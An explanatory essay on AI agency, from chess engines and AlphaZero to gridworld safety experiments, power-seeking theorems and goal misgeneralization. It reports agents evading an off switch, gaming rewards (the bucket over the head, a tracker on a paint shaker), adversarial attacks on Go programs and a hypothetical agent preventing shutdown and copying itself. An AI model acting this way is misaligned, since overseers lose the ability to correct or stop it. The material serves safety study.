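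Whether a chess engine passes the adaptation test depends on whether editing its rules counts as giving the engine information about a change or as building a different engine. If someone edits the rules so that stalemate counts as a win, the engine's search will immediately start to aim for stalemate, without anyone rewriting its strategy. The thermostat with the cooling heater could not do this. But the engine adapts only to changes that someone writes into its rules. It wouldn't learn the new rule by losing games, and it could lose the same game in the same way indefinitely.

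### Wanting to win

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the chess engine in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In a passage quoted in Kraus's review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), they observe that Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps, exploits its opponent's mistakes and wins. They describe this as "wanting" to win, but do not mean that it has feelings. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, gives a behavioural definition, under which an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change.

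They then argue that training will tend to produce wanting. Rewarding wins will strengthen whatever helps to win, such as protecting the queen, so a mind "being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want". *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains why this might hold outside chess. A driver who has memorised a series of turns can follow one route, while a driver who has learned the street map can plan new routes. Similarly, a system that models the world and searches for plans will cope with more obstacles than one that follows fixed rules, so training for success on varied tasks should favour the system that plans.

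The same page has an answer to the claim that only the programmers have goals. Deep Blue's engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion, while Deep Blue searched through chess moves and steered the board. It would be a mistake to credit the engineers with the search or Deep Blue with a desire for their fame. The Utrecht author can therefore be right about where the goal came from without that settling what the program does with it.

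*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, rejects the approach. It argues that a computer is a device that follows simple instructions and has no wants. We may be unable to predict what a program will do, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can work this out from a program's code, but that isn't evidence that the program has desires. If an AI seems to pursue a goal, the post argues, that is a property of its training, and treating the system as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

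One reader asked in reply whether human brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, following instructions at a low level is compatible with having desires at a higher one. The objection also doesn't address the definition Yudkowsky and Soares use, since they claim only that Stockfish steers towards winning, which nobody disputes. *Machine wanting* (2013) argues that wants are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one, but this also doesn't address the behavioural sense of the word.

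The critics have a stronger case about what follows from calling an engine an agent. We have to look at how a system works to know what it will try to influence, and Stockfish tries to influence only the game on the board. A hand-written engine is also poor evidence that training produces agents, because it plays to win without having been trained.

An objection in the discussion of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an earlier version of the argument, is that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X, because it might answer just as well about Y. Chess engines work this way when people use them for analysis. The same program will find the best move for White and then the best move for Black, and it does nothing if the user ignores its advice. So it is more accurate to say that an engine set to play one side of a game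 wants to win than to say this of the program itself. The danger remains, however, since someone can connect a system that answers such questions well to one that acts on its answers.

Experiments on newer systems may provide better evidence on this than chess does. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes one from the AI company Anthropic, in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3 per cent of the time, for the same transcripts, when told that a positive grade would. The reviewer, a critic of the book, took this as a sign that the models act on the consequences they anticipate, but did not yet count that as having a goal. The experiment resembles the adaptation test, but the instructions described the consequences and called them punishment,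 so the models had little to work out for themselves.

### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

AI researchers used chess as an experimental system long before it became an example in arguments about risk. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called it the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, recalled that Kronrod may have been defending himself against physicists who resented the computer time he spent on a chess match between Moscow and Stanford. He thought this was probably in 1966, though he later gave the year as 1965, as Ensmenger does.

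McCarthy compared chess in AI research to fruit flies in genetics. He imagined someone in 1910 advising the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to study elephants because they are far more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have answered that fruit flies produce a new generation in two weeks, cost little to feed and can be kept by the thousands in a bottle. Chess had similar advantages, with exact rules, a clear winner and many recorded games.

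But McCarthy came to think that the field had wasted its fruit fly. After Deep Blue's victory, in McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997), he compared computer chess to a genetics that had spent its time since 1910 breeding racing *Drosophila*. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He listed three features of human play that programs would need for harder problems and that tournament engines lacked:

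- People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did this too, but from about 1969 programmers had them examine every move, because selective programs sometimes discarded good ones.
- People dismiss a move that resembles one they have already rejected elsewhere. An early Soviet program could do this, while later ones rejected the same moves millions of times.
- People divide a position into parts. On a board 32 squares wide they would play almost as well as usual, but McCarthy expected existing programs to be unable to search it deeply.

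In 1974, Hans Berliner used an endgame position to argue that chess programs needed a global strategy, since a program looking five plies (single turns) ahead would miss the winning plan. In 1989, McCarthy asked entrants at the computer chess world championship to try the position, and their programs all solved it by brute force in three to twenty seconds, without such a strategy. McCarthy said a person would instead decide to walk the king around the pawns and capture one from behind, and would find the position no harder if the king started several squares further away.

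Ensmenger explains why brute force won. Shannon preferred programs that concentrated on promising lines, but he described only the exhaustive method in detail, and it was easy to program, hard to break and simple to improve one part at a time. One version fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Tournaments and ratings made the progress from each faster computer visible, which mattered to AI researchers in the 1970s, when other projects were disappointing and funding was falling. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

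Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory. McCarthy was a little kinder, because he credited researchers who had worked on chess outside tournaments. One of them, Barbara Liskov, showed that what chess books teach about certain endgames is mainly how to tell whether one position is better than another.

Ensmenger was writing about the history of science, but his account is also relevant to how people picture agents. Minimax separates the goal from the search and assumes that the program has a complete list of actions and perfect information about the board. These features suited a game with fixed rules. They also make the engine an unusually clear example of a system with a goal, but one should not expect every capable system to have them.

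By 2011, some researchers hoped that Go would be a better test problem for AI research than chess. A position in Go can offer up to 361 moves, far too many for the methods that worked in chess. Ensmenger reported that the best Go programs still played only as well as advanced amateurs.

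## AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules of each game but no human games and no advice on strategy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reported that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, had started from databases of human games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without them.

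In alignment arguments, AlphaZero usually represents a machine that becomes highly skilled without human examples and quickly surpasses human level. It is also the standard example of a system that combines learned judgement with explicit search.

### How it chooses a move

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, which is an estimate of how much the search should explore that move. It also outputs a predicted result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).

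The search runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet. The network evaluates it, and the search adds the predicted result to the running average of every move on the path. To decide which move to follow at each step, the search favours moves with a high average, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. A standard formula for this gives each move the score

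Q + c·P·√(total visits)/(1 + visits)

where Q is the move's average predicted result, P is the network's probability for it, "visits" counts the simulations that have tried it, and "total visits" counts the simulations that have tried any move from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose that c = 1 and that a position has only two legal moves, which have had 100 visits between them:

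- a knight move with Q = 0.5, P = 0.2 and 60 visits scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 10/61, or about 0.53
- a pawn move with Q = 0.4, P = 0.8 and 40 visits scores 0.4 + 0.8 × 10/41, or about 0.60

The search explores the pawn move next, even though the knight move has the higher average value so far. Each further visit shrinks the pawn move's bonus. If neither average changed, the search would visit the pawn move 25 times in a row before it went back to the knight move. When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

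Minimax engines such as Deep Blue don't average in this way. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the final choice. The network also lets the search concentrate on promising moves. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero's search is closer to the selective search that Shannon preferred and chess programmers gave up in the 1970s.

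### How it learns

AlphaZero starts with random settings in its network. It plays both sides of a game, running 800 simulations before each move, and the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the network to bring its predicted result closer to the actual result, and its probability for each move closer to that move's share of the visits. If the search in the example had stopped at 100 visits, training would have pushed the network's probabilities for the knight and pawn moves from 0.2 and 0.8 towards 0.6 and 0.4.

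Apart from a term that keeps the network's parameters small, the error that training tries to reduce is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result, v is the predicted one, and the sum runs over the legal moves, with π for a move's share of the visits and p for the network's probability. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A prediction of 0.8 would have cut it to 0.04.

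The search usually chooses better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network can improve by imitating the search. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

In chess, this loop ran for nine hours and 44 million games. Google used 5,000 of its specialised processors to play the games and another 64 to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 0.64, equivalent to an advantage of about 100 Elo points. The two programs ran on different hardware, so the match doesn't show exactly how much of the advantage came from learning.

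*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward), calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. The training method is general, but Silver and colleagues used it to train a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go.

The distinction affects whether AlphaZero passes the adaptation test. If stalemate became a win, AlphaZero's search would apply the new rule wherever it reached the end of a game, as a hand-written engine's would. But the network would keep evaluating all other positions by the old rule until it had trained on new games. The finished program therefore adapts only partly on its own, and much more fully when its training process is included.

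### What the network knows

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so its network might have represented the game in ways that no human could follow. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) by looking for human concepts inside the network. They used the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as king safety and mobility, and wrote 116 other concepts, such as whether a position contains a fork or a pin.

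The researchers took positions from 100,000 recorded games and measured the activity in each of the network's 20 layers. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting the concept from a weighted sum of this activity, and tested it on positions it hadn't seen. Some concepts are easy to work out from the board itself, so the researchers trained other probes directly on the board for comparison. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe couldn't fit just anything.

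The probes predicted many concepts better from the network's internal activations than from the board. Many of the concepts appeared at about the same time early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. At first, the network's evaluation of a position depended mostly on which pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run gave very similar results. But as McGrath and colleagues point out, probes detect only correlations. They show that the network contains information about king safety, but not that it uses this information to choose moves.

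AlphaZero also seems to have learned things about chess that human players don't know. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in its games that are absent from human games, and used the network's internal activity to extract new chess concepts. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system, and worked with four of the world's top grandmasters to confirm that people could understand and apply them.

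AlphaZero's search looks ahead by design, but it is a separate question whether its network does too. The network produces its move probabilities in a single pass, and nobody programmed it to consider later moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. The study used tactical puzzles with a single best line that is hard to find without considering later moves.

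The researchers also intervened on the network, which gives stronger evidence than a probe. In one test, they replaced the activity at one square with activity from a different position and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. The effect was unusually large at squares where later moves in the best line would land. In another test, they cut a single link that seemed to carry information between the squares of present and future moves. This also hurt the network's choice far more than cutting most links would.

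Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they didn't claim that Leela compares alternatives, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This behaviour varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles where the network seems to find the right move partway through its computation and then drops it. The paper concludes that habits learned in training can override the look-ahead.

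These results are some of the best evidence that ordinary training can produce something like a learned optimizer, which had until then been mostly a theoretical worry. But they come from a favourable case, because networks like Leela's learn by imitating the output of a search, and Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that chess may reward looking ahead more than most tasks do. There is also no sign that Leela's look-ahead serves any goal other than playing good chess.

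### How to beat a superhuman program

KataGo is one of the strongest Go programs and works in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders, even though they did not play Go well themselves.

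The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs it had never trained against, which suggests that the weakness comes from something these programs have in common. Human experts could also learn the attack and use it to beat the programs consistently without a computer's help. An obvious defence is adversarial training, in which a program plays against the attack and learns from its losses. Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained this way.

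Under the Elo formula, a score of 0.97 corresponds to an advantage of about 600 points, which makes no sense for a player that isn't good at Go. Elo ratings put every player on a single scale and work well for predicting games between ordinary opponents. But an opponent that has searched for a strong engine's particular weaknesses may beat it, so the argument that we can predict the engine's victory without predicting its moves needs a qualification.

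As far as anyone can tell, KataGo was still trying to win when it blundered. Its failure was a lapse in competence, unlike goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. The failure gives some reason to doubt that a system that is superhuman on average will be superhuman in every situation, but no reason to expect its weaknesses to be easy to find.

### What AlphaGo Zero says about the speed of progress

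Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about "foom", the possibility that a single AI system would improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to advance gradually, as many companies accumulated knowledge and specialised components. Yudkowsky thought that a better architecture could matter much more.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. AlphaGo Zero discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and did better. It had a simpler design than earlier versions, came from a single laboratory and reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being nowhere near beating a professional to being far better than any human. This happened without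 any AI system improving its own design, the process at the centre of his original argument.

Hanson replied that the debate was about abilities as broad as the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of computer science's many simple, general tools that give superhuman results on particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists and for fitting lines to data. He expected more such tools, but thought that broad abilities would still require complex combinations of them, and that one more tool was little evidence either way.

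AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists evidence that could change his view, including examples of a single large innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero looks like such an example if success at one game counts, and Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree mainly about whether it does. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero was "clearly" not a general AI, but argued that if progress had to be slow and depend on many separate components, even progress in Go shouldn't have looked the way it did.

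Yudkowsky argues well against the idea that expertise must always build up slowly. But the three days are more impressive as a measure of computing speed than of efficient learning. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in training, and a person who played ten games a day would need more than 5,700 years to match that. Practice on this scale is possible only where a game takes very little time and few resources to play. Yudkowsky anticipated a reply of this kind, that many facts about the real world are slow to learn. He answered that people should state this openly as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

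### A model for safe training

Paul Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same program. Reinforcement learning normally requires a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. But AlphaGo Zero's network also learns by imitating the combination of itself and tree search, which is slower but more capable than the network alone.

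Christiano proposed keeping this loop but replacing the tree search with another slow step, which he called amplification. For example, a system that answers questions could break a hard question into parts, call itself to answer each part and then combine the answers. Training would teach it to give the combined answer directly, and the improved system could then repeat the process on harder questions. If the system started out aligned, and if each round of amplification preserved its alignment, the result might be very capable and aligned. He accepted that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment, but thought that letting a system "think longer" might.

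In a critique published by MIRI, Yudkowsky objected that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. The parts might each carry out a few steps of a powerful optimization method that none of them understood, so none could tell whether the whole system was using it for good or harmful ends. He argued that Christiano would need a narrower assumption that rules out such cases. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the imitation step is itself unsafe, because a network trained to reproduce aligned answers may learn something else that happens to produce them.

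The analogy with Go also has an important weakness: a system that answers questions about ethics or policy gets no definite result to learn from. Another commenter noted that someone eventually wins a game of Go, even when both sides play badly, and this keeps the network's judgements tied to who actually wins. Without such a result, a system whose amplified answers are slightly worse than its original ones will learn to imitate the worse answers.

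### From the board to the world

AlphaZero's success depended on conditions that most real tasks lack. It has a perfect model of its world because its designers supplied the rules, which its search uses to compute the exact result of each move. It can easily play millions of games without hurting anyone. The rules also determine unambiguously who has won, so getting a high reward is the same as doing what the designers wanted.

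AlphaZero's goal, like that of a hand-written engine, is confined to the board. Silver and colleagues showed that AlphaZero gets stronger with more thinking time, so more computing power would help it. But it can't represent a computer, and no legal move would give it more computing power.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, accepts much of this. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that such agents never moved from simulations to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. AI companies turned instead to systems trained on human text, which can do many more things. But Silver and Sutton think this shift lost the ability of agents to discover knowledge for themselves. They want to combine that ability with the wider range of newer systems, in agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. They cite AlphaProof as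 an example. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs, generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In mathematics, a checker can still verify whether a proof is correct. For other tasks, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurements of the world. If a user asks for help getting fit, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. A neural network would choose and combine these signals, and the user's reports of satisfaction would correct it when it rewarded the wrong thing.

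The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes responded in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement-learning agents that plan with a model of the world. He expects these agents to resemble MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game, more than they resemble language models. But he thinks Silver and Sutton's plan for controlling such agents would fail. An agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a user's fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off.

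User feedback would catch many such failures, and Byrnes agrees that finding a problem, switching the agent off and adjusting the reward works well today. He expects this to stop working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and treat it as another obstacle. Such an agent chooses plans using its learned estimate of their value, and the reward can correct that estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer.

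Byrnes argues that language models are a misleading guide to these agents because they learn much of their behaviour, including ordinary decency, from human text. An agent that learned mainly from reward would lack that decency unless its designers found a reward that produced it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that designers write these reward functions in code, where it is harder to express what they want than in ordinary language.

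AlphaZero supports a premise that both sides of this dispute share, that learning from experience together with planning can take a system far beyond its human examples. It can't settle the dispute, because its reward has no loophole of the kind Byrnes describes and it can't represent the people who might correct it. The safety of Silver and Sutton's plan depends on whether feedback can fix the reward before the agent can plan around the fix.

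## Reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds

A gridworld is a small simulated world made of squares, in which a program moves one square at a time and collects rewards. Reinforcement-learning researchers call whatever chooses the moves "the agent", regardless of how it works. The program is therefore an agent by definition, but we can't infer from this whether it has a goal or would protect itself.

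Like Russell's story about the coffee robot, a gridworld is usually a Markov decision process. Imagine a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, with a small prize on square 1 and a large one on square 5. The episode ends when the agent reaches either prize. This Markov decision process has five parts:

- The states are the squares that the agent can occupy.
- The actions are left and right.
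- The transitions give the result of each action in each state. Here the agent always moves one square in the direction it chose, but on an icy floor the transitions would be probabilities.
- The reward is 5 for reaching square 1, 10 for reaching square 5 and 0 for any other move.
- The discount is a number that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Here it is 0.9, so a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts as 9.

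"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

We can find the best policy by working backwards. From square 4, going right earns 10 immediately. From square 3, going right leads to square 4, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. From square 2, going right is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and going left is worth 5, so the agent should head for the large prize. If the discount were 0.6, going right from square 2 would be worth only 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6, and the agent should take the small prize. A reinforcement-learning agent doesn't start with these figures, so it has to try actions and see which ones lead to reward.

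Researchers like grids because they can compare an agent's learned policy with the best possible one and see exactly where the agent went wrong.

### Visible reward and hidden performance

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built the first comprehensive set of gridworlds for studying safety problems. The grids are at most ten squares by ten, and episodes last at most 100 steps. In many of the grids, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 point per step. They argued that such simple worlds could serve as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated setting.

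Each grid has two scores. The agent learns from a reward function, while a performance function that it never observes measures what the designers want, including safety.

One grid is based on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box stands between the agent and the goal. Pushing it straight down opens the shortest route but leaves the box stuck in a corner. Pushing it to the right takes two more steps, but the agent could later push it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the suite, reports a reward of 45 for the short route but a performance of only 35, because the hidden performance score subtracts 10 for a box in a corner. The longer route scores 43 on both, so an agent that maximises reward will trap the box in the corner to gain 2 points.

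Another grid has an off switch. The agent has to cross a square that has a 50 per cent chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode, which represents people stopping a warehouse robot before it hits someone. A button away from the direct route disables the freezing. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't frozen, but a frozen agent loses about 100, so the direct route averages 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29. The route past the button takes 12 steps and always earns 38. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher on it, with 42 against 38.

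Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. In a grid where a box blocked the way to the goal, both learned to push the box into a corner, where it could not be moved back. In a boat race that gave points for crossing certain squares in the right direction, both went back and forth over a square instead of completing laps. In a garden where the reward depended on how many tomatoes looked watered, both learned to put a bucket over the agent's head, which made every tomato look watered.

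These failures are not very surprising. The agents had no information about the hidden score and, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, neither algorithm was designed to deal with such problems. The grids illustrate well what happens when a reward leaves something out, but they don't show how often real rewards do.

The off-switch result is more informative. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't, even though both learned from the same reward in the same grid. A2C learns how well its own behaviour turns out, interruptions included. Rainbow estimates how good each action would be if the agent could follow the best policy afterwards, so the interruptions don't lower its estimate for the direct route. For this to work, Rainbow had to learn from the action that was actually carried out when the mechanism overrode the agent's choice. Omohundro infers how an agent will respond to being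 switched off directly from its goal, but here the learning algorithm also mattered.

### The power-seeking theorem

Russell's coffee robot example shows that an agent can have an incentive to prevent its shutdown. Zador asked how often this would happen, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave a mathematical answer.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left switches it off permanently. Going right leads to a hall from which it can enter any one of three rooms and stay there. Only the reward in the state where it ends up counts. If we draw the rewards for the off state and the three rooms independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so going right is optimal three times in four. With 999 rooms, going right would be optimal 999 times in 1,000.

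The argument also works without random draws. Suppose being off is worth 9 and the rooms are worth 5, 3 and 1, so the agent should go left. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the states. Six put the 9 on the off state and 18 put it on a room, so most rearrangements favour going right. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the final outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

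The paper defines a state's power as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of ½, the average of a single draw. The hall has a power of ¾, the average of the highest of three draws. Going right therefore gains power, and it is also optimal for most reward functions.

The largest example in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a single final state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to these states make it optimal to avoid the ghost.

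The result about final states applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about its next reward would be equally likely to prefer either direction at the fork. The odds also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the left-hand path let the agent choose among three ways of being switched off, each with its own reward, the two directions would be equally likely to be optimal. The theorem is about keeping options open, which doesn't always disadvantage others. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others.

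A more serious objection is that nobody makes an AI system by drawing a reward function at random and finding the optimal policy for it. Designers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the rearrangements they count are much more likely than others. Trained policies are also rarely optimal outside small problems. The theorem is therefore an answer to Zador's question for reward functions, but he was asking about systems that people would build.

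Alex Turner himself came to doubt that the theorem mattered. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the result, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objected that it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

Later theorems rely less on optimality. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* considers many ways of making decisions, including random choice and choices based on learning. Its argument depends on whether a process is retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as where the reward is, can redirect it to a different outcome. At the fork, if moving the high reward from the off state to any room would send the agent to that room, the counting argument works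 even for an agent that makes mistakes. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the theory to the effects of training. These results answer the objection about optimal policies better than the one about frequency, because training may still make some goals far more likely than others.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Trained agents often fail when their surroundings change. In another of the 2017 grids, an agent learned to cross a bridge over lava, and the researchers then moved the bridge by one square. Agents trained with either algorithm were no longer competent, and ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

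*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

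The reward in the CoinRun experiment matched exactly what its designers wanted, unlike the one in the boat race. The agent scored badly on this reward, whereas an agent that exploits a faulty reward gets a high score. Training had never distinguished between "get the coin" and "go right", because both earned the same reward.

"Go right" was only one of several possible descriptions of what the agent had learned, and it might instead have been heading for the wall behind the coin. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent was trained together with a critic, a second component that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference. The agent and the critic had apparently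 learned different substitutes for the same goal.

Similarly, in a maze experiment, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a third experiment, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. After training in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, it was placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, pursuing a means to reward even though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

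More varied training helps. The CoinRun agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in even 2 per cent of its training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. This remedy requires the designers to know which features to separate, which is easy with a coin and a wall but much harder if they can't list the features that happen to go together in training.

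These experiments show that goals can misgeneralize, and they give researchers agents to study, but they also don't measure how often it happens. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the maze to a 2019 proposal by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger for deliberately causing this failure.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the network inside one of these agents. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions of the mouse, each with cheese in a different-sized region at the top right of the maze, and this study concentrated on the one trained with a five-by-five-square region. It found that the network pursued different goals in different contexts, which suggests that looking for its one true goal may be a mistake. The researchers could also partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity in parts of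 the network that tracked the cheese. This is better evidence of a goal than the mouse's route alone, because it identifies something inside the network that helps to steer the mouse.

### Planning that nobody programmed

A mouse can head for a corner without planning. Sokoban is a better test of planning, because pushing a box the wrong way can prevent the agent from solving the puzzle many moves later.

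*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a Sokoban agent that used a type of network called DRC. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model for predicting the results of its moves and no search procedure. The researchers trained probes to find information relevant to planning in the network's internal activity, looked at how plans developed there, and then confirmed that altering the plans changed what the agent did.

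The agent's method resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time. During training, the agent began to form plans at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra computation before acting, as one would expect of a planner.

Unlike Leela's chess network, the Sokoban agent had no search to imitate, so the finding by Bush and colleagues is stronger evidence that reward alone can produce planning. But researchers use Sokoban because planning helps solve it, so training on other tasks might not produce planning.

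### Two ways of measuring agency

Two proposals take a quantitative approach to questions such as whether the CoinRun agent had the goal of going right or just a habit of pressing the right-hand key. Both use small grids, where the calculations are feasible.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's stances into rival hypotheses about a system. The device hypothesis is that the system follows a table listing an action for every situation, while the agent hypothesis is that it acts to achieve some goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each hypothesis from the system's behaviour.

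A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose something in a grid of 100 squares takes the only shortest route to a square ten steps away. If it were a device that followed one of four directions assigned at random to each square, the probability of this route would be (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. If it were an agent that never made mistakes, and its goal was equally likely to be any square, the probability would be 1 in 100. The route is about 10,000 times more likely under the agent hypothesis, because a single goal determines all ten moves.

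Langosco and colleagues used the method to estimate the probability that various gridworld policies were agents. One policy had learned to reach a goal in a fixed place, and it still went there after the goal was moved. The method gave a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that this policy was an agent. The probability was equally high for a policy that always found the goal, but only about 7 per cent for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The method can therefore distinguish a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that no longer acts competently. In larger worlds, however, the calculation soon becomes impossible, and it's hard to decide in advance how likely each possible goal is.

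*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. We consider policies that pursue the goal more or less reliably but are otherwise as random as possible, and choose the one that best fits the system's behaviour. The score is how much better this policy predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and the goal is on the right. If it always goes right, the score is 1 bit per choice, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score falls to about 0.53 bits if it goes right 90 per cent of the time, and to 0 if it goes right half the time.

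Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for anything the system can't influence. Shah observed that everything maximises some utility function. The measure can address this by considering only goals about the states of the world, not the system's own actions. A robot that twitches without changing anything else then isn't scored as having a goal of twitching.

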